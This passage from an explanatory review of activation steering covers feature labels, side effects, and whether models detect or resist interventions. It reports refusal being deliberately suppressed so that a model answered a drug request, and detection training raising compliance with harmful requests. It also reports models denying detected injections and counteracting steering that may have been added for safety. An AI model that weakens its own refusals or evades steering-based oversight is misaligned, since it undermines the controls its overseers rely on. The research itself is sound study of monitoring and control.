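Within the range, many features affected answers on the topics they seemed to represent. Amplifying a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and amplifying one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. But amplifying the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while amplifying a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9%.

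Raising the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Someone who trusted the label might have turned this feature up to make the model fairer. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and that the label may be misleading. An automatic process had labelled the features based on the texts that activated them. A label made this way can identify a feature's topic, but not whether strengthening the feature makes the model more or less biased.

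Steering worked better with two features, "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality". Amplifying either one tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature reduced age bias by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ.

The study's methods limit what can be concluded about the side effects. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, which left visible noise in the scores, and they steered the user's question as well as the model's reply. In a preliminary comparison, written prompts on abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of steering. Some of the spillover may therefore occur with any method, because the views appear together in the training text.

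Ahsan and Wallace (2025) later found a similar gap between reading and steering in medicine. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, they conclude that sparse autoencoders may help identify cases where a clinical model relies on demographic information when it shouldn't. Steering with the same tools was of little use for reducing the bias on realistic tasks.

### Testing a label at more than one strength

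Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and check the label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this check is too narrow. They vary the strength and compare steering with one feature to steering with several at once and to steering in random directions.

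One of their examples is a feature in a small Qwen model that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active in passages where the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each strength:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

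When the feature was amplified at +500, the model often replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher. This should not happen if the label describes what the feature causes.

Suppose a controller adjusts this feature's strength to raise the disclaimer rate from 88% to 95%. Between −500 and 0, more strength meant more disclaimers, so the controller increases the strength. The rate then falls, the error grows, and the controller keeps increasing the strength until no disclaimers are left. If the controller measured the feature's own activation instead, that activation would rise to its setpoint while the disclaimers disappeared.

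The Qwen result is less clean than the table suggests because the model was partly breaking down at +500. Only 12 of its 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A Gemma model gave a clearer case, since its text stayed about as varied as normal when a similar disclaimer feature was steered at −200. The disclaimer rate fell from 97% to 61%, and the share of answers written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The drop in disclaimers could be predicted from the feature's label, but the shift to "we" could not.

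Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to the fact that steering strong enough to change the model's style also degrades its text. Some features behaved much as expected. For example, amplifying one about humans creating art raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50% to 99%. The study therefore shows that a label can fail in this way, but does not measure how often this happens.

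Suppressing three Qwen features together, those for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, caused damage that suppressing one did not. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were suppressed at that strength, some recipes kept their usual structure but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

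The combined push was also 1.9 times the size of a single one. To check whether size explained the damage, the researchers tried 50 random directions that changed the activations' length and angle by about the same amount. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions, compared with 7 of 72 with the three features. They never appeared in 360 answers with five other groups of three features at the same combined size, but those groups caused between 8% and 54% of answers to break down in other ways. The type of failure depended on which features the researchers suppressed, but suppressing any three features of that kind was risky.

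In Gemma, amplifying three features together ruined 58% of answers to ordinary requests. Amplifying a single feature at the same strength ruined none, and random changes to the activations as large as the combined change ruined under 2%. A limit that is safe for each feature separately may therefore be unsafe when several controllers act at once.

The standard checks for broken text missed much of this damage. They look for very short answers and long runs of the same word or character, and they flagged none of the Qwen answers at +500 in the table. Most of those answers repeated whole phrases, which the checks don't count. An automatic loop that used such a check as its stopping rule would have kept going.

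### Evidence that readable concepts can be steered

Some recent results are more favourable. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025, published in *Science* in February 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted concept vectors from open models and used them for both monitoring and steering. Predictors built on the vectors detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the outputs. The team also tested steering on hundreds of concepts and found newer and larger models easier to steer. The vectors worked across human languages.

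UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* covers 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. Finding a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

The team's main tool, the Recursive Feature Machine, finds predictive directions. It learns to predict a label from a model's activations, measures which changes in the activations most affect its prediction, and uses the strongest direction as the concept vector. This procedure doesn't test whether the model uses that direction, so the success at steering suggests that predictive directions are often causal too. That success doesn't show that they always are, or that the best vector for detecting a concept is also the best for producing it.

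Whether a concept can be steered also depends heavily on how its vector is extracted. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) used the *Science* paper's 512 concepts as a benchmark. It changed how the vectors were extracted and nearly doubled the number of concepts that could be steered. Steering may therefore fail because the researcher picked a poor vector, even if the model has a usable direction for the concept.

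The dispute over sparse autoencoders is also about selection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions, such as mentioning baseball in a poem. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowers it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoder features in this test, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering.

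Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison disadvantaged the features because it used existing automatic labels and one steering strength for all of them. They relabelled features in Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if its activity predicted well which posts had that tag. They then filtered the matches with a measure of each feature's effect on outputs, kept the best 50, and chose a separate strength for each from 20 options.

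With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adds a small set of new weights. They still scored below prompting. The paper's title says that features can outperform simple baselines, but its text describes the work as a partial rebuttal.

The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts may be easier, since prompting also improved with the new labels. But easier labels alone would not explain why the features nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept.

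Removing the filter for a feature's effect on outputs reduced performance only modestly, so features chosen purely because they predicted a topic could usually produce it too. Topics may be a favourable case, because text about baseball tends to continue with more text about baseball. A feature that recognises the topic therefore helps predict the next word. Discussions of gender bias have no such simple relation to whether the model's own answers are biased. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

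### Effects on refusals

Refusal is an off-target effect worth testing separately, because either an increase or a decrease can matter. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model toward safer behaviour. The model then refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question in the reasoning tests, so something other than refusal caused those losses.

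UC San Diego reports that researchers deliberately reduced the concept of refusal in a model to expose a weakness. The model then answered requests it would normally turn down, including one about using an illegal drug.

The same thing could happen by accident when the aim is harmless. Suppose a researcher builds a cheerfulness vector from friendly answers and flat ones, and most of the flat answers are refusals. Subtracting the flat average from the friendly one then gives a vector that partly points away from refusal, just as the apology vector partly pointed toward anger. How much this weakens refusals depends on the model, the examples and the steering strength. A test of cheerfulness would not reveal the problem, since the model may still become more cheerful. The researcher has to compare the rate of harmful answers with and without steering, even if the aim is unrelated to safety.

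### Why large additions damage text

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) identifies sensitivity to scale as a critical drawback of adding vectors. One explanation is that a large addition makes the activation too long, so some methods rotate the activation toward the concept and keep its length fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether rotation helps.

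They describe each activation by its length, or norm, and by its alignment with the steering vector. The alignment is the reading v·h divided by the length of h, with v scaled to length one. It is 0 if h is perpendicular to the vector and 1 if h points the same way. Suppose an activation has length 10 and alignment 0, and someone wants an alignment of 0.7. Three ways of getting there give different results:

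| Method | Part along the vector | Everything else | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Addition | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |
| Rotation at the same length | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation with 20% more length | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |

Adding a concept to an activation leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, but rotating the activation toward the concept while keeping its length fixed necessarily shrinks the rest by 29%.

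The study tested steering for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activations scaled to length one detected these concepts about as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. So the information about each concept was mainly in the direction of the activations.

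The activation vector's length still affected text quality. At an alignment of 0.7, keeping the original length often caused much higher perplexity than addition, even though both methods produced the same direction. Allowing 20% more length reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the main task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best increase may be larger, since 20% was the most tested.

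These results are evidence against the idea that longer activations damage the text. As more of the concept is added, it takes up a larger share of the activation. The concept accounts for 9% of the squared length at an alignment of 0.3 and 49% at 0.7. The rest has to represent the grammar, the subject and everything else the model needs to continue the text. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that extra length helps by leaving more room for this information.

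Extra length may also help by diluting the later layers' response to an unusual input. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so the next step receives the same input from all three steered activations in the table. The model then adds that step's output to the unscaled stream, where it has less effect if the stream is longer.

Adding a fixed amount of a feature also turns short activations further than long ones. In the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied, activations had an average length of about 1,577 in the prompt and 840 in the answer. If an activation starts perpendicular to the feature, adding 1,000 turns it by about 32 degrees at the prompt average and 50 degrees at the answer average. A strength that seems safe on prompts may therefore be too high while the model is generating its answer.

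Changes in angle and length don't fully explain the damage from steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's random directions changed both about as much as their three features did, yet caused different damage. Limits on angle and length can rule out some dangerous settings, but settings within those limits still need testing.

### What to measure before closing the loop

Before a reading is used to control an intervention, someone needs to measure how the behaviour responds to the intervention across the full range of strengths the controller may use. This response also determines whether the loop is stable. In the simplest loop from the previous section, each step multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the controller's gain times the change in behaviour per unit of strength. If that change is three times larger than expected, a safe K of 0.8 becomes 2.4 and the loop overshoots further at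 each step. If the change has the wrong sign, K is negative and the error grows from the first step.

The Qwen disclaimer feature shows both problems. Between −500 and 0, the disclaimer rate rose by about 3 percentage points for every 100 units of strength. Between 0 and +500, it fell by about 11 points per 100 units. A controller tuned on the first range would move the rate in the wrong direction in the second, and by about three and a half times as much as its designer expected. The controller's limits should keep the strength within a range where the rate changes in only one direction and the text stays intact.

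Researchers have to measure behaviour separately from the reading. Adding 5v raises the reading along v by 5 whether or not the behaviour changes, so that rise is not evidence that steering worked. A classifier or a person who judges the finished text gives independent evidence. This matters even more when researchers use probes as training rewards.

Steering with random vectors of the same size helps to show whether the chosen direction is responsible for a change in behaviour. If the random vectors change the behaviour as much, the chosen vector is probably just disrupting the model. Random vectors can't stand in for an unsteered model, though, because in Qwen they cut the variety of vocabulary by about a third. Prompting the model for the behaviour is also a useful comparison, because it may achieve the same result with less risk.

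The tests should also cover abilities, refusals and behaviours that seem unrelated, with all planned interventions running together. People should read some of the answers in addition to using automatic scores, since the usual detectors can pass text that is mostly repetition.

A reading that fails these tests can still be useful. The anger feature in the customer-service example predicts apologies well enough to alert a supervisor, who can read the conversation and decide what to do. This use requires only that the feature's predictions remain accurate on new conversations.

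## Models that detect or resist an intervention

Some models can report that someone has altered their activations. Some also occasionally stop partway through an off-topic answer and start again while the steering continues. A controller that doesn't account for these responses may estimate the strength of its steering incorrectly.

### Concept injection

The standard test of whether a model can detect steering is concept injection. Researchers add a concept's vector to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Lindsey ran this test on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025). To make a vector for bread, for example, he contrasted a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" with those for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts"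 into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because steering a model toward bread makes it write about bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

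Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a strong "dust" vector led Opus 4.1 to describe a faint speck of dust as if it were there. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. With an "ocean" vector, it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

The wording of the question also affects the model's answers. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Supervisors therefore can't count on a steered model to report a change unprompted.

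Injections can also alter a model's account of its own earlier behaviour. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but if he had added the vector for that word to the activations before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. A steered model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence about what caused the answer, because the steering may have changed the explanation too.

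### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts, and scored detection separately from naming. These are their results at the best layer for each measure:

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
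| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Lindsey's 20% required both detection and the right name, so it is comparable to the second column of percentages. The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, and Qwen's rate depends on the setup. In a later experiment, its baseline across most layers was between 19.0% and 36.6%. The false-alarm rates come from few trials, so zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 50 with up to about 6%.

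Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the concept, they might instead make related guesses, such as "butter" when the injected concept was bread.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that they could change naming without changing detection much. When they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the injected word, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In another experiment, they stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words,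 depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model names the concept correctly, it does so because the steering makes it more likely to write about that concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree, because when their model chose from a list of concepts, its choice depended on which concept they had injected. It picked "love" in 38.9% of trials with a love vector, about eight times as often as in other trials. But it picked "programming" in 99.7% of trials with a programming vector and in 43% of trials with other vectors, and it rarely identified bread or cats. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design can't distinguish recognizing a concept from the ordinary effect of steering, which also raises the probability of the matching word.

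*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates detecting an injection from identifying the concept by measuring how often steering alone makes a model name the concept. It tested six models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and never reported an injection when there was none. But it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under steering alone. Gemma 3 27B did name concepts more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone. On 100 new concepts, it reported the injection and correctly attributed the concept to its thoughts, not to the image, in 33% of trials. Some models may therefore identify concepts as well as detect changes, but a report such as "I detect a thought about apples" is better evidence that a concept was injected than that the concept was apples.

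### Ruling out a bias toward "yes"

To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injections did not make it say yes more often.

Smaller models can appear to detect an injected thought when the injection has only biased them toward answering "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how much an injection raised Llama 3.1 8B's preference for "yes" over "no", both on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical in size and had a correlation of 0.999, so a general bias toward "yes" explained all of this model's apparent detection.

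A bias toward answering yes can also be specific to strange questions about minds. Lederman and Mahowald asked steered models whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model, and at many layers the models said yes as often as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, under strong steering, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But a zero false-alarm rate without steering doesn't mean that a steered model's reports are reliable.

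Asking *where* the injection happened avoids the problem, since a bias toward yes doesn't favour any particular place. Hahami and colleagues showed models five sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which one it was. At the best settings, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters chose correctly about 65% and 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Those figures depend heavily on the layer and strength used. Averaged over many settings, and with ten sentences, the same models scored only 14.4% and 16.8%, where chance is 10%.

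Another objection is that a model that reports a change to its activations is only detecting an anomaly, not introspecting. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, attribute this view to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. The dispute matters less for control than for theories of introspection, because an anomaly detector can also change what the model writes.

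### How a change might become a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage circuit that produces these reports in Gemma 3 27B. By default, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No". In layers soon after the injection point, "evidence carrier" features respond to the altered activations and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models can detect a change without identifying it.

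They also tested whether detection could come from a single direction that promotes "yes". If it did, subtracting one concept's vector from another's might produce a yes, but the opposite subtraction would push toward no. Both subtractions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily. A single direction cannot explain this result, although one direction did account for part of the effect.

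The ability seems to come from the training a model gets after it has learned to continue text. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Macar and colleagues then compared successive versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and first found detection without false alarms after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce this ability.

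Preference training may also teach models not to mention what they detect. When the team removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the model's next word from the activations at each layer. In trials where a model answered no, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers reversed this. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't detected an intervention, and an intervention that weakens refusals may also make the model report steering more often.

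Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the units in a layer that choose which earlier tokens to copy from. They gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters a prompt containing ten labelled tokens and injected a vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none", and the team scored only the first token of the answer so that the model could not use its own text as evidence. Average accuracy on injected trials was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% by chance. The models were less reliable when nothing was injected. Llama answered "none" in 63% of those trials on average, and in only 13% when the labels were digits in random order.

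The team found 32 "gate heads" in each model's middle layers that affect whether it reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports. To separate these roles, they combined activations from different runs, such as the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at position 3 and the router heads' outputs from a run with one at position 7. The models then named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%. When the team reset the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, the models reported far fewer positions, even if the router heads' outputs still encoded the location.

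The size of a change had little to do with whether a model located it correctly. At the same injection strength, concepts that the models located well changed the gate heads' keys only 8–22% more than other concepts did, but those changes aligned 20–80% more strongly with the heads' queries. A limit on steering strength may therefore prevent a model from reporting some interventions but not others.

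The two studies examined different parts of the network and used different tasks. Macar and colleagues found that MLPs about 70% of the way through Gemma were necessary for detection. Zou and colleagues didn't test MLPs, and they measured accuracy on test concepts that had worked well in calibration. But both studies found that the components that determine whether the model reports a change are separate from those that determine what it says about the change.

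### What training adds

Training can make detection much more reliable. *Steering Awareness* retrained seven models on examples with 500 concepts and then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2% of trials, with no false alarms on unaltered prompts.

The paper explains why such a detector is possible with a simple statistical model. If someone adds a known vector v at strength α, and activations normally vary in a bell curve, then the strength of the evidence for a change is

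α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ records how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations go together. In the simplest case, v has length one and the variation along it is independent of the rest. The formula then reduces to α divided by the usual standard deviation along v. Adding 4 in a direction where activations usually vary by 1 gives a value of 4, which is easy to detect. Adding 4 where they usually vary by 8 gives 0.5, which is easy to miss. In keeping with this, detection by Gemma 2 9B rose sharply with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

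The trained models nevertheless detected only vectors similar to those in their training. When researchers extracted vectors for the same concepts with methods that gave quite different directions, Gemma detected them less than 10% of the time, even when the vectors had the same length. This may be partly because the training data taught the models to reject random noise. A trained detector could therefore miss a steering vector built in an unfamiliar way.

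The researchers also tried to steer five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. Detection training made this easier:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered wrong answers before | Steered wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
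| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the increase may come from the trained model's better coherence. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent and so could not contain the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The paper also suggests that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the computation in a way that cancels the vector.

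Detection training also had harmful side effects when the models were not being steered. Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the retraining at 90% strength raised Gemma's mathematics score to 33.2% without reducing detection.

Hahami and colleagues developed Introspection Fine-Tuning, which trains models to identify which of ten sentences contains an injection. It raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6% to 60.6%, with little effect on general abilities. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, reaching 34.7% and 28.3%. Training with random vectors raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%.

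Hahami and colleagues also report that the training transferred to a new task, in which the model chooses which of two sentences was injected more strongly. One version of the training raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The untrained model had tended to choose the weaker injection, and training mostly removed that error, so the result is little evidence of a general ability to read internal changes.

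### Restarts in steered answers

A model can also recover from steering without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five Llama and Gemma models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while amplifying an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token of the answer.

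In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward the topic of body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation. An AI judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

A steering strength that barely affects an answer with one feature can ruin it with another. McKenzie and colleagues therefore searched for a separate strength for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Setting strengths this way also made the test similarly difficult for models of different sizes.

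The judge looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, which gives a self-correction rate of 3.8%. The other four models stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. The method would miss a model that returned to the topic without saying so. It is also unclear from the study whether the difference between models comes from size, design or training.

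Steering vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. In a separate test, self-correction was most common when steering was slightly below the calibrated strength. Stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that contribute to self-correction. They compared Llama's activations when its answers matched the questions and when the answers were shuffled, and found 26 features that differed. Zeroing these features reduced the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing 26 similar features chosen at random gave a rate of 4.2%, so the reduction wasn't just a result of removing active features. The reduction is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the main comparison included nearly 5,000 answers.

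The features explain only part of the behaviour, since most self-corrections still happened when they were removed. About half of the features were no more active, or were less active, when the answer was off-topic, so they don't form a simple off-topic detector. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 features lowered successful self-corrections from about 12 to 9, with roughly 240 answers in each condition. This difference is too small to settle whether the effect generalises.

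### What triggers a restart

Self-correction might not involve detecting the steering at all. The model might simply read its own off-topic text and respond to it. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and presented them to Llama 3.3 70B as the start of its own answer, without steering. They compared the result with steered answers to the same questions:

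| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |

The steered rate is lower than the earlier 7.4% because the comparison needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the restart less likely to succeed. The self-correction rate therefore does not measure how often the model detects steering.

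The model's recovery after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering is still active. It could occur because a model that has written a few sentences on the right topic tends to stay on that topic. The team tested this with 447 self-corrections by giving the steered model an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text. Its continuations scored 30.4 on average, compared with 8.7 without a passage. The text that followed real self-corrections scored 54.5, so recent on-topic text explained about half of the improvement.

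The other half may come from some internal process, or the correction may be more useful context than an ordinary passage. Selection could also contribute, because an answer counts as a self-correction only if the second attempt is better than the first, whereas the comparison includes every continuation.

McKenzie and colleagues observed that a steered model sometimes restarts its answer and then stays closer to the question. This doesn't show that the model wants to resist, because human text contains many such corrections and a model can reproduce the pattern without any goal concerning its own activations. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. A phrase such as "wait, I made a mistake" is therefore not evidence of effective self-monitoring, let alone of a motive.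 The experiments also don't test whether a model would resist for strategic reasons, because the steering was irrelevant to anything the model might be trying to protect.

### Consequences for a controller

A model that counteracts steering makes the same intervention less effective. Suppose a controller is set to hold a behaviour score at 4, and each unit of steering normally raises the score by 1. If the model cancels half of the effect, a controller that adds up past errors will raise the steering strength from 4 to 8 to bring the score back to 4. If the model then stops counteracting the steering, the score will jump to 8 before the controller can respond.

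The loop may also become unstable. The simplest loop is stable only if its overall gain, K, stays below 2. If someone tuned K to 1.2 while the model was cancelling half of the effect, K rises to 2.4 when the cancellation stops, and each error is larger than the last. Real self-correction is less regular. It appears suddenly and in a small minority of answers, so it is hard to account for when calibrating a controller.

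A reading taken where the vector is injected wouldn't reveal that the model is correcting itself. The software keeps adding the vector during a self-correction, so the reading may stay high after the text has returned to the original topic. If the controller responds to the text instead and increases the steering strength, it may stop the self-corrections only by making the text incoherent.

Instructions in the prompt can change how much a model counteracts steering. McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Llama 3.3 70B then restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and its self-correction rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator could use such a sentence to defend a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but in an ordinary product the same sentence could weaken the effect of a steering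 vector that the operator had added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model has no way to distinguish harmful from protective steering. They haven't tested steering for honesty or against harmful content, so nobody knows whether models counteract it at similar rates.

These responses also complicate tests that use steering, including the audits that some developers run before releasing a model. If a steered model reports an injection or restarts its answer, the conversation then contains text that would not appear in ordinary use. That text may change the model's later behavior, and a researcher could mistake the change for an effect of the steered concept. Conversations without such text are easier to interpret, but detection could still affect the results, because a model's middle layers can register an injection even when the model denies it in its answer.

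## Models that change their own internal state

In the experiments so far, a researcher or an automatic controller decided how to steer the model, but the model can also decide this itself. Researchers can give it steering vectors as tools, which it calls by writing a short command. Or they can show it, after each sentence, a score computed from its activations and tell it to raise or lower that score without a tool.

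A model that changes its own internal state can learn the effect of its last change only from the words already in the conversation and from what the KV cache stores about them. Self-regulation therefore depends on how much the model can tell about its own state and on whether it can still act when that state has gone wrong.

### Forty steering vectors as tools

Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of UK AISI built the first kind of loop in the study whose cache comparison was described earlier, published in June 2026. They gave the tools to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters and are small by current standards. Most of the study was done at a hackathon, and AI tools wrote much of the code, so the large effects deserve more trust than the exact numbers.

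The models could choose from 40 vectors. Ten stood for emotional states such as calm, anxious and melancholic, and six for states of mind such as focused, creative and "dumbed down". Nine were named after real drugs, from caffeine to LSD, and eleven after fictional ones. The other four stood for honesty, sycophancy, the Golden Gate Bridge and goblins.

The team made each vector from about 150 short stories told by a narrator in the relevant state, using a method that builds on Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). As usual, they subtracted the average activations for stories told by a neutral narrator from the average for these stories. The LSD vector therefore captures how a story differs when its narrator has taken LSD, and nothing about the drug's chemistry. The team scaled all the vectors to the same length, so that equal doses would change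 the activations by equal amounts, and gave each vector its own default dose.

One tool, take_drug, needs the name of a vector and a dose. Once the model calls it, the software adds that dose of the vector to the residual stream at every new token. A second tool, clear_effects, stops this but leaves the steered entries in the cache.

The team used the vectors in three settings. In free play, the prompt told the model to explore the tools however it liked. In a recognition test, the model had to identify which vector the software had applied. In the task setting, it solved mathematics problems with the tools available. The free-play prompts described the vectors as drugs in some runs and as "cognitive aids" or "vectors" in others. Each version also had placebo runs, in which the tools appeared to work normally but the software added nothing. Comparing the steered and placebo runs shows the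 effect of the steering, because the names and instructions were the same in both.

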